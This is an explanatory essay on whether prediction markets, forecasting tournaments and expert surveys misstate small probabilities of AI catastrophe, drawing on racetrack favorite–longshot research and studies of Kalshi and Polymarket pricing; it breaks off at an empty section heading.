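# Why markets and crowds may misstate small probabilities of AI catastrophe

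## Forecasts by markets and crowds, and what it means to misstate a small probability

Most public estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe come from prediction markets, forecasting tournaments, forecasting websites and surveys of experts. Each combines many people's judgments into one probability, called an *aggregated forecast*. For AI catastrophe, this probability is usually small, often a few percent for the rest of the century and well under one percent for the next few years.

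Researchers who study gambling have reported since 1949 that bets on *longshots*, outcomes that the market prices as unlikely, tend to return less per dollar than bets on likely outcomes. This pattern is called the *favorite–longshot bias*. If a bet that pays $1 costs 3 cents but wins only 2% of the time, bettors are overpaying, and anyone who reads the price as a 3% chance gets too high a figure. Whether published figures for AI catastrophe are also too high depends on why bettors overpay and on whether people who forecast an AI catastrophe do anything similar.

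### From a price to a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The *contract price* is what one contract costs, and traders and journalists commonly read a price of 3 cents as a 3% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% expects an average payout of 5 cents, and so has reason to buy at 3 cents. Someone who thinks it is 1% would rather sell, or buy the opposite contract for 97 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until it settles somewhere among the traders' estimates.

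Polymarket, one of the largest of these exchanges, creates contracts in pairs. If one person offers 60 cents for "Yes" and another offers 40 cents for "No", the exchange converts the combined dollar into one share of each. The site then displays the midpoint between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will take, or the last trade if those prices are more than 10 cents apart. In Polymarket's example, a highest bid of 34 cents and a lowest asking price of 40 cents appear as 37%, although a buyer would actually pay 40 cents. The difference hardly matters for a contract near 37 cents. But a contract with a highest bid of 1 cent and a lowest asking price of 5 cents would appear as 3%, even though the asking price is five times the bid.

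News reports usually leave out such details. When rumors about President Trump's health spread over Labor Day weekend in 2025, a $15 bet on the exchange Kalshi would have paid $100 if Vice President Vance took office by the end of the year. Fortune reported the odds as 15%.

Economists disagree about how much a price reveals about traders' beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argued that even when traders are indifferent to risk, the price gives only partial information about the center of their beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that under a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' mean belief. The size of the gap depends mainly on how averse traders are to risk and how widely their beliefs vary. A two-cent gap matters little when the price is 50 cents,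 but when the price is 3 cents, the mean belief could be 1% or 5%. Even a price that matches the mean belief can misstate the probability, because that belief may be wrong.

### From many answers to one figure

A survey has no price, so researchers have to choose how to combine the answers, usually by taking the median (the middle answer) or the mean. The two can differ widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high answers raises the mean without changing the median.

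The gap was wider still on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities without staking money. By around January 2025, forecasters there had submitted 44 predictions on the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000?* The median was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%. The site displayed 1% as the community's prediction, which did not show that some of the 44 forecasters were close to certain of disaster.

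Tournaments add incentives and discussion. The one that matters most here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-run forecasting questions, among the 169 participants. The other 80 were experts in fields that bear on existential risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, worked through them in teams, and explained their reasoning in writing, with prizes for good explanations.

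Forecasters can't be paid for being right about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organizers used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of others scored highest. This rewards knowing what the crowd thinks, which may or may not go along with being right about the future. The high scorers were also less worried. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100 among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. She cautions that superforecasters did better on this measure because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and talk to each other a lot.

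The make-up of the expert group also matters when comparing the two medians, because the experts differed from the superforecasters in more than expertise. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quotes the finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in these risks. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The two groups argued for four months, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other.

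### Two ways to be wrong about a small number

The usual test of a forecaster is *calibration*, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it prices at 70 cents occur. A single outcome proves very little about calibration. In December 2021, a Kalshi contract on German COVID cases exceeding 35,000 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then paid out. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) lists this among the market's big misses. Perhaps it was one, but even in a perfectly calibrated market, about three in every hundred contracts priced at 3% would pay out.

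There are two ways to measure miscalibration. The *probability error* is how often the event happened minus the price, in percentage points, so a negative number means overpricing. The *ratio error* is the stated probability divided by the true one. If a crowd states 1% for an event whose true chance is 0.1%, the probability error is only −0.9 points, but the ratio error is 10.

Now take an event with a true chance of 50% and a stated chance of 50.9%. The probability error is again −0.9 points, but the ratio error is only 1.018. If the stated probability is *p* and the true probability is *q*, a buyer who pays *p* for the contract earns on average *q*/*p* − 1 per dollar, before fees. The buyer loses an average of 90 cents per dollar in the first case and less than 2 cents in the second. Returns per dollar, the usual measure in racetrack betting, therefore depend on the ratio error.

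The same is true of decisions about very large losses. If a disaster would kill 800 million people, a tenth of the world's eight billion, the expected toll is 8 million deaths at a probability of 1% and 800,000 at 0.1%. A government that spends a fixed sum for each expected death it prevents would spend ten times as much at 1% as at 0.1%. Raising the probability from 50% to 50.9% would also add 7.2 million expected deaths, but it would increase the budget by less than 2%. A crowd can also understate the risk. If it states 0.1% for a 1% risk, its forecast is off by only 0.9 percentage points but would justify only a tenth of the precautions that the risk deserves.

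Common accuracy scores barely change when a forecaster misstates a small probability. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected score by 0.000081, whereas answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. Counting outcomes is also a slow way to detect the error, because a hundred questions in which nothing happens are consistent with either probability. If the events are unrelated, the chance that none of the hundred happens is 37% when each has a true probability of 1%, and 90% when each has a true probability of 0.1%.

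Nobody has even a hundred comparable cases for existential risks. A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow.

### What the forecasts are about

The XPT used two thresholds. An *AI catastrophe* meant AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *AI extinction* meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000. The medians that Hadshar reports are these:

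| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' forecasts for 2100 are between five and eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Their forecast for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high, although the gap is only about 0.02 percentage points. At least one group's forecast for 2030 is therefore wrong by a large factor, but no calibration test that measures error in percentage points would detect it.

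It helps to keep three kinds of question apart, because the incentives and the available evidence differ between them.

*Survivable disasters* are events that kill a great many people but leave survivors who can settle bets. The XPT's catastrophe question mostly covers these, though it also includes extinction. The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel answered a question with the same 10% threshold as the XPT's, but only under assumptions about the pace of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and at 10% if it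 is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. To get one overall probability, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is.

In mid-October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 33% chance that world population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period by 2100, from any cause. On a separate question later that month, the forecast was 27% that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. If catastrophe means roughly the same thing in both questions, the forecasts imply about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe, which is much closer to the estimate from the XPT's experts than to the one from its superforecasters.

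If humans go extinct, no one will be left to collect a payment or check a forecast. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) stood at 2% in late October 2025, with 76 forecasters. In the same month, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1%, with about 1,800 forecasters. Taken at face value, this one-point difference makes AI alone twice as likely to wipe out humanity as all causes together. The difference may arise partly because the first question allows for a few thousand survivors and the second does not, and partly because different people answered.

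The difference between survivable disasters and extinction also matters in prediction markets. Only seven people had traded in Manifold's play-money market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, and the price was 5%. One commenter objected that in most scenarios where AI kills that many people it kills everyone, so the market covers the narrower case in which hundreds of millions die and Manifold still works.

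*Precursor events* are smaller harms, government actions and technical milestones that might come before a catastrophe. Questions about them settle sooner, and many don't involve small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the same 2026 round, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave 50% to the United States, Britain or the European Union restricting the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Only questions of this sort have begun to produce a track record on AI. The 38 XPT questions in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* include AI benchmarks but no catastrophe.

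Real-money trading on AI has mostly been about which company would have the top model by a certain date. Asterisk found dozens of these markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in volume.

### The argument from longshots

The simplest case for distrusting the published figures has three steps:

1. Markets and crowds overstate unlikely events.
2. An AI catastrophe is an unlikely event.
3. So the published figures for AI catastrophe are too high.

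Either premise could be false. The first generalizes from people who stake their own money, often on races that finish within minutes. Traders on prediction markets face different fees and much longer waits, and survey respondents stake no money. Even where the first premise holds, the size of the bias matters. If superforecasters' probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is twice what it should be, the corrected figure is still about 1%.

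The second premise depends on what "unlikely" means. Betting researchers sort outcomes by price, and in studies of prediction markets a longshot is usually a contract below 10 cents. The superforecasters' 2.13% would qualify, while the experts' 12% would not. But the argument works only if the event is actually unlikely. If the true chance were 20%, a forecast of 2% would be ten times too low. Someone who treats the low forecast as proof that the event is unlikely, and then concludes that the forecast must be too high, is assuming much of what they set out to show.

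The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a bias is an average over many bets. Some longshots are underpriced even at a track where most are overpriced, so the argument holds only if AI catastrophe resembles a typical longshot. One difference is that a typical longshot pays its backers when it wins, while a bet on AI catastrophe might not. The argument hardly applies to precursor events, since an event forecast at 62% is not a longshot. If the favorite–longshot bias applied there at all, it would suggest that the figure is too low.

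## The favorite–longshot bias at the racetrack

That average comes mostly from horse racing, where economists have the odds and results for millions of horses. Nearly every kind of bet in those records loses money, so the favorite–longshot bias there means that bettors lose more per dollar at long odds than at short odds.

### Odds, pools and the take

Odds give the profit on a winning bet. At 10/1, a winning $1 bet earns $10 and returns the dollar staked. At 1/1, or "evens", it earns $1. A claim to $1 if the horse wins therefore costs 1/(odds + 1) dollars, or 50 cents at evens, about 9 cents at 10/1 and about 1 cent at 100/1.

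American racetracks use *pari-mutuel* betting, in which all bets on which horse will win a race go into one pool. The track keeps a percentage, called the *take*, and the people who backed the winning horse divide the rest. Bookmakers have to honor the odds they quote, but pari-mutuel odds depend entirely on how bettors split their money, and they keep moving until the race starts. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) gives an example in which bettors put $1,000 into a pool and the take is 10%, which leaves $900. Each dollar bet on the winning horse gets back $2 if $450 of the bets were on that horse, or $1.50 if $600 were.

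In the first case the horse is at evens, and its price of 50 cents suggests a 50% chance, although only 45% of the money was on it. Suppose the other $550 was on a single rival. The rival would pay about $1.64 per dollar, for a price of 61 cents, and the two prices would add up to 111 cents. They can't both be probabilities, since one of the two horses has to win and their chances must add up to 100%. Multiplying each price by 0.9, the share of the pool that the track pays out, gives 45% and 55%.

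Real takes are larger. *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019) covers 30 American tracks, where the take on simple bets ranged from 15% to 21% and averaged 17%. Someone who doesn't correct for the take will conclude that bettors overrate every horse, including favorites. Bookmakers build a similar margin into their odds, but Jullien and Salanié warn in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (2005) that this margin may change from race to race, which makes it harder to remove.

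### Measuring the bias

Nobody knows a particular horse's true chance of winning, so researchers group horses that started at similar odds and count the winners. If a fraction *p* of the horses at odds *R* won, a $1 bet on each earned *pR* − (1 − *p*) on average. Suppose 1,000 horses start at 20/1 and 35 win. Betting $1 on each costs $1,000 and returns 35 × $21 = $735, a loss of 26.5%.

The benchmark for that loss is the take. If bettors divided their money exactly in line with the horses' chances, every group would lose the same percentage, which would be 17% at a track with a 17% take. With a longshot bias, losses are above the take at long odds and below it at short odds.

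### The record since 1949

In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), Griffith analyzed 1,386 races from 1947. For each group of horses with similar odds, he multiplied the number of winners by the payout per dollar, corrected for an average take of 13%, and compared the result with the number of horses entered. If 200 horses each pay $20 per dollar bet and the odds are accurate, ten of them should win, because 10 × 20 = 200. If only seven win, the product is 140, and bettors have put too much money on that group. Griffith found that the product exceeded the number of entries at short odds and fell below it at long odds, with the crossover at a win probability of about 16%.

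He also thought the crowd estimated horses' chances rather well, since the two curves he drew nearly coincide. After submitting the paper, he repeated the analysis on races from August 1934, when he assumed bettors had much less money. The crossover was almost the same, at 18%.

Larger studies followed. Jullien and Salanié recount that Weitzman used about 12,000 races at four New York tracks from 1954 to 1963 and sorted the horses into 257 classes by odds. In *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977, reprinted 2008), Ali analyzed 20,247 harness races and grouped horses by their rank in the betting instead of their odds. He also found that bettors exaggerate low chances of winning and understate high ones.

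The standard figures now come from *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010), which uses the official record of every American start from 1992 to 2001, about 5.6 million after excluding problematic races. Snowberg and Wolfers wanted the data to test rival explanations of the bias using bets on combinations of horses, but it also gave the most precise measurement of the bias up to then. Bets at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%, bets on randomly chosen horses lost 23%, and bets on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%.

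The random bettor loses more than the take because he bets as much on each longshot as on each favorite. The crowd bets far more on favorites and loses only the take. The 5.5% figure is harder to understand, because Green and colleagues read the same study as showing a loss of about 15% on horses at evens, and the favorite in a race often starts at longer odds than that. The figures for longshots look more reliable, since the two American datasets roughly agree at 50/1, with losses of 45% in the older one and 47% in the newer.

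### How far off the probabilities are

If bets on a horse at exactly 100/1 lose 61%, as bets on its group do, a one-dollar bet returns 39 cents on average. A winning bet returns $101, so the horse wins 0.39/101 of the time, or 0.39%. Its price implies a probability of 1/101, or 0.99%, before correction for the track's take. Snowberg and Wolfers kept only races whose odds implied a take between 15% and 22%. Correcting for a take of 18% lowers the implied probability to 0.81%. The probability error is then −0.42 percentage points and the ratio error is 2.1. Without the correction, the ratio error would appear to be 2.6.

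The table repeats this calculation for the newer American data, which cover 238,297 starts and were collected by Green and colleagues over 17 months between 2016 and 2018. The first four rows use the average take in those data, 17%, and the last row is the case just worked out.

| Odds | Average loss | Probability after correcting for the take | Implied share of winners | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
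| 1/1 | 15% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 0.98 |
| 20/1 | 29% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 1.2 |
| 30/1 | 37% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.3 |
| 50/1 | 47% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| 100/1 | 61% | 0.81% | 0.39% | 2.1 |

The bias is mild until the odds get long. In Snowberg and Wolfers's data, bets on horses at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 lost about 18%, which is roughly the track's take. Those odds correspond to winning probabilities of about 8% to 16%, which includes the 12% chance that the XPT's AI experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2100. If racetrack corrections applied to AI forecasts, which is far from established, the experts' 12% would hardly change, while the superforecasters' 2.13% would fall to about 1.5%.

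Racetrack data offer very little guidance on still smaller probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers had too few horses beyond 200/1, or about 0.4% after the take, to estimate anything there. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 is below that limit, and their 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 corresponds to odds of about 8,000/1. The ratio error in the table grows as the odds lengthen. It may well keep growing, but extending the trend that far would be guesswork.

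### Other countries and other sports

The bias also appears outside the United States and outside pari-mutuel pools. Snowberg and Wolfers added 2,725,000 starts from Australia, where bookmakers compete with a state-run pool, and 380,000 from Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. The bias was about equally clear in both countries. Jullien and Salanié studied a separate set of 34,443 British flat races from 1986 to 1995 and report that bettors lost about 25 pence per pound staked at 10/1 and less than 10 pence at evens.

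Hong Kong is the best-known exception. Busche and Hall found no sign of the bias in 2,653 races there, and Busche later got the same result from another 2,690 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan. These samples are small compared with the American one, but they are larger than Griffith's, which was big enough to reveal the bias. Green and colleagues also identify New Zealand as an exception.

They also found that the bias varied widely within the United States. Bets on longshots and favorites lost about the same at some of their 30 tracks, but at others the bias was severe, and random bettors lost as much as twice the take. The differences were too large to be due to chance.

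Green and colleagues trace the bias to the *morning line*, the odds that the track's oddsmaker publishes before betting opens. The oddsmaker is supposed to predict the final odds but rarely lists a horse at longer than 30/1. A morning line of 30/1 implies a chance of about 3%, but only 83 of the 7,869 horses listed at 30/1 (1.1%) won. Bettors corrected some of this error, and the final odds on these horses averaged more than 50/1. Tracks with less accurate morning lines tended to have a stronger bias. The correlation between the morning line's inaccuracy and the returns to random betting, which are lower where the bias is stronger, was −0.63.

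On this account, some bettors believe the morning line. This explanation would also fit Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, where tracks publish ratings instead of predicted odds. But a correlation across 30 tracks could reflect other differences between them. The explanation also doesn't obviously extend to places without a morning line, though Green and colleagues suspect that bookmakers' odds have the same effect in Britain.

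In some team sports the bias has appeared in reverse, with underdogs returning more per dollar than favorites. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, a study mainly of sports contracts on Kalshi, cites reversals in baseball and hockey for *money-line* bets, which are bets on who will win. Other papers also examine the hockey reversal, including Woodland and Woodland (2011), *The reverse favorite--longshot bias in the National Hockey League*. But *Prospect Theory and the Favorite Long-Shot Bias in Baseball* (2023) presents new evidence of the ordinary bias in baseball.

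Basketball and football look more like racing, at least for some bets. In *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020) studied 36,609 college and professional games and found the usual favorite–longshot bias in money-line bets. They found no strong relationship between a team's strength and its returns in spread bets on the same games. In a spread bet, the favorite has to win by more than a set number of points, so each side has a roughly even chance.

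The reversals probably matter less for AI forecasts than the exceptions in racing do. Baseball underdogs seldom have less than a 25% chance of winning, so their returns are weak evidence about events with a 1% chance. Hong Kong's tracks have real longshots and a betting pool much like the American one, so a bias that applied to all unlikely events should have appeared there, but it was missing. It is better to treat the bias as a common feature of certain betting markets and to check whether a new market shares whatever causes it in those. Without that check, the fact that American bettors overrate 100/1 horses doesn't justify halving a published probability.

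### What racing has and AI catastrophe lacks

Racing researchers can detect errors in small probabilities because they have many cases. If 10,000 horses start at 100/1, the corrected odds imply about 81 winners, while the rate calculated above implies about 39. Luck is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The horses are also similar enough to put in one group, but there is no such group of cases for AI catastrophe.

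Racing also produces clear results quickly. Jullien and Salanié note that a racetrack bet lasts for a single period, so its return can be calculated exactly. Betting data have another advantage, according to Moskowitz and Vasudevan, because bettors' beliefs don't affect the outcome. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe, however, might affect what happens if a high figure leads governments to take precautions that work. The forecast would then look too high, even if it was accurate when it was made.

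The last difference is that racetrack bettors get regular practice. The American tracks in the newer data ran seven to ten races a day, so a regular bettor saw several results in an afternoon and lost money on each mistake. Yet the bias that Griffith found in 1947 was still there in 2018. Feedback therefore does not necessarily eliminate the bias, and a lack of feedback does not necessarily make it worse. People who forecast an AI catastrophe could make much larger errors than racetrack bettors, or could err in the opposite direction.

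## Whether today's prediction markets overprice unlikely events

Prediction markets charge far lower fees than racetracks, and traders can sell a contract before the outcome is known, so traders ought to be able to correct overpriced longshots more easily. Older evidence on whether they do is mixed. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) note in *Makers and Takers* that Berg and Rietz found no favorite–longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange best known for election bets. Page and Clemen did find one on InTrade, but only in trades made well over ten days before a market closed. Kalshi and Polymarket now offer far more data than either exchange did.

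### Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. They left out markets open for less than 24 hours and contracts with less than $1,000 in total trading. For each contract, they took the last price before the market closed and the last price at each 24-hour step before that, for as long as the contract had traded, up to ten days. This gave them 156,986 Yes prices, or 313,972 prices counting the No side of each trade. About a third were 10 cents or less.

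People who bought at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees. Those who paid over 50 cents made a small profit. At low prices, even slight overpricing causes heavy losses. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

The average contract in the study lost 20% before fees, even though one trader's loss on the exchange is another's gain. This is because the average counts each contract's percentage return equally, whatever the contract cost. In the 5-cent example, the Yes buyer loses an average of 2 cents on 5, or 40%, and the No buyer gains the same 2 cents on 95, or 2.1%. The two returns average −19%.

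Kalshi's records also show which trader in each trade was the *maker*, who posted the offer, and which was the *taker*, who accepted it. Across all prices, makers lost an average of 9.64% and takers lost 31.46%. Takers paid a fee, but on a 5-cent contract it came to about a third of a cent, or 7% of the price, which is far too little to explain a 60% loss. Makers paid no fee and still lost money on the cheapest contracts.

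The bias persisted even in the fifth of contracts with the most money staked. Takers who bought at 10 cents or less lost heavily on every day of a contract's life that the study examined. The final day may exaggerate the bias, however, because nearly 30% of the Yes prices are last trades before the close, when the outcome is often almost settled. Moshrefi studied 23 million trades on Kalshi's basketball, baseball and hockey games from spring 2026 and found that prices closely matched how often the contracts won between four hours and half an hour before the close. In the last ten minutes, though, hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Some of the losses on cheap contracts may therefore come from people who bet on teams that are almost certain to lose.

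Bürgi and colleagues also built a model in which traders disagree about an event's chance and choose whether to post offers or accept them. Disagreement alone could not reproduce the losses, because it predicted that makers, the traders who post offers, would profit most on the cheapest contracts, where they actually did worst. The model fitted when traders' average belief was shifted 6% to 12% of the way from the true chance toward 50%. With a 9% shift, traders would on average give an event with a 15% chance about an 18% chance. But they would also give an event with a 0.1% chance a 4.6% chance, which is hard to believe when so many contracts on the exchange trade at a cent or two. The formula describes average returns in ten-cent price bands and was never tested on events that rare.

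There is some sign that the bias is fading, but not for cheap Yes contracts, and a contract on an AI catastrophe would be one of those. The researchers fitted a straight line relating the profit on a Yes contract to its price. The slope, which would be zero if there were no bias, fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, though it had been almost as low in 2022. Together, the line's slope and intercept imply that a 5-cent Yes contract was overpriced by 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in 2025. The implied overpricing of a 5-cent No contract fell from 2.8 cents to 0.1 cents.

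### Polymarket, averaged three ways

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used a much larger sample of 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. After dropping unsettled markets and some suspicious trades, they calculated what each of 561 million purchases, worth $22.5 billion in total, would have earned before fees if held until the market settled. They applied the usual 10-cent cutoff for longshots to purchases of both Yes and No. Longshots made up 18% of purchases but only 1.2% of the money.

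Polymarket groups related contracts under a heading that it calls an event. The event "Presidential Election Winner 2024" contained one contract on Donald Trump, another on Kamala Harris, and others on further candidates. Most events have a single contract, but the largest has 144. The answer to whether longshots lose money depends on how a researcher handles these groups:

| What counts equally | Average return on longshots | 95% interval | Average probability error |
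|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points |
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 points |
| Each event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 points |

(In the middle row, the probability error gives equal weight to each one-dollar claim bought, not to each dollar spent.)

One set of trades can produce all three returns. Suppose longshot buyers earn 20% on one event's only contract and lose 10% on each of another event's nine contracts. Their average return is −7% across the ten contracts but +5% across the two events, because the nine losing contracts then count as one. If 95% of the money went to the second event, the return per dollar is −8.5%.

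The pattern was similar on Polymarket. Events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, so giving each event equal weight raised the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Spending was also concentrated in events where longshots did badly, so weighting events by spending lowered the average by 23.4 points. A few very large events account for much of the second effect. Without the ten largest, the loss per dollar falls from 19.35% to 10.6%.

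The equal-contract figure is also sensitive to which contracts are included, despite its narrow interval. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the equal-contract return on longshots rose from −6.3% to +30.7%. The return per dollar stayed negative, at −24.4%.

Which average to use depends on the question. The return per dollar measures what longshot buyers as a group would have lost by holding to the end. It is less useful for judging whether to believe one contract's price, because the amount of money in other events is irrelevant to that judgment. For a stand-alone question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by some date, the closest comparison may be the 198,231 events that had only one contract. Longshots in those events lost 2.3%, a much weaker bias than in the headline figures. But most of those events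 were probably bets on cryptocurrency prices, since crypto accounts for about two-thirds of all events on the site.

### Losing money on contracts that win too often

In the table's first row, longshots won more often than their prices implied, so their average probability error is positive, but they still lost money on average. This can happen because each return is the error divided by the price.

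Suppose half of a group of contracts cost 1 cent and win 0.5% of the time, while the other half cost 8 cents and win 10% of the time. The win rate minus the price is −0.5 points for the first half and +2 points for the second, for an average of +0.75. The returns are −50% and +25%, for an average of −12.5%. A researcher who averages the errors will conclude that longshots are too cheap, and one who averages the returns will conclude that they are too expensive. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that the 1-cent contracts are too expensive and the 8-cent contracts are too cheap.

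For catastrophe forecasts, the return is the more relevant of the two measures because it depends on the ratio error. On Polymarket, the average claim bought below 10 cents cost 1.17 cents and paid out 0.94% of the time. That is a ratio error of 1.24, about the same as for racehorses at 20/1. A −60% return on Kalshi corresponds to a ratio error of about 2.5, or slightly less after fees.

Polymarket's bias extends beyond very unlikely events. With contracts weighted equally, claims were overpriced in every price band from 4 to 50 cents and underpriced in every band from 50 to 99 cents. The largest errors were in the middle, where claims at around 35 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied and claims at around 60 cents won 7.3 points more often. Below 4 cents, the errors were small and varied in direction. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tried a 5-cent cutoff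 for longshots, which reduced the loss with equally weighted contracts to 0.5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

By contrast, the return per dollar on longshots below 5 cents was still a loss of 17.9%. When the researchers excluded purchases at 2 cents or less, the loss was 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. This is fairly good evidence that money spent on Polymarket contracts between 2 and 10 cents earned poor returns, but the evidence about cheaper contracts is much weaker.

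### Technology, politics and other subjects

Polymarket sorts its markets into seven categories. Contracts on AI models would most naturally belong under Tech, and contracts on AI laws under Politics.

| Category | Longshot return, contracts weighted equally | Longshot return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% (interval includes zero) |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
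| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% (interval includes zero) |
| Finance | −2.6% (interval includes zero) | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% (interval includes zero) | +18.1% (interval includes zero) |

Longshots in Tech lost money on both measures, by similar amounts. The sample of 3,647 contracts is small for Polymarket, and the interval for the equal-contract figure runs from a 6% loss to a 36% loss. The evidence of bias is clearer in Politics, but the size of the bias is uncertain, because a price of 5 cents would correspond to a true chance of 4.2% on one measure and 2.7% on the other.

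Sports is the main exception. It supplies more than half of the contracts with longshot purchases, so it pulls Polymarket's overall average toward zero. Anyone applying that average to a political or technical question would probably correct too little.

A third study agrees that subject matters. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted a curve that raises the odds implied by a price to some power, called the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the prices need no stretching. Above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, so longshots are overpriced and favorites underpriced. A 10-cent contract implies odds of 1 to 9. With a slope of 1.5, and no general tilt toward Yes or No, the true odds would be 1 to 27, a chance of 3.6%. These are some of the slopes on Kalshi:

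| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before close | One week to one month | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Politics also has a higher average slope on Polymarket (1.45) than sports or crypto (both 1.06). But Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in Kalshi's slopes is noise, because thousands of trades may all depend on one election.

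Bürgi and colleagues got a different result for the same exchange. Their slope was smaller for politics than for most other subjects, and they could not distinguish it from zero. This may be partly because they counted each contract's daily price once, while Le's slopes give more weight to large trades. When Le counted every trade equally, the political slopes fell by an average of 0.33. On Kalshi, large political trades were made at more distorted prices than small ones, but on Polymarket this difference was not reliable.

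Le's slopes are also a poor guide to very cheap contracts, because the analysis covers only prices from 5 to 95 cents. Even at the bottom of that range, they seem to correct too much. A slope of 1.45 implies that a 5-cent political contract on Polymarket has a 1.4% chance of paying out, so its buyers would lose about 72% on average. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured losses of 16% and 46% on political longshots. The two samples differ, and a general tilt toward Yes or No could explain some of the gap. But a curve fitted mostly to mid-range prices can be badly wrong at the extremes, so it isn't a safe way to correct a 2% forecast.

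### Who loses, and under what conditions

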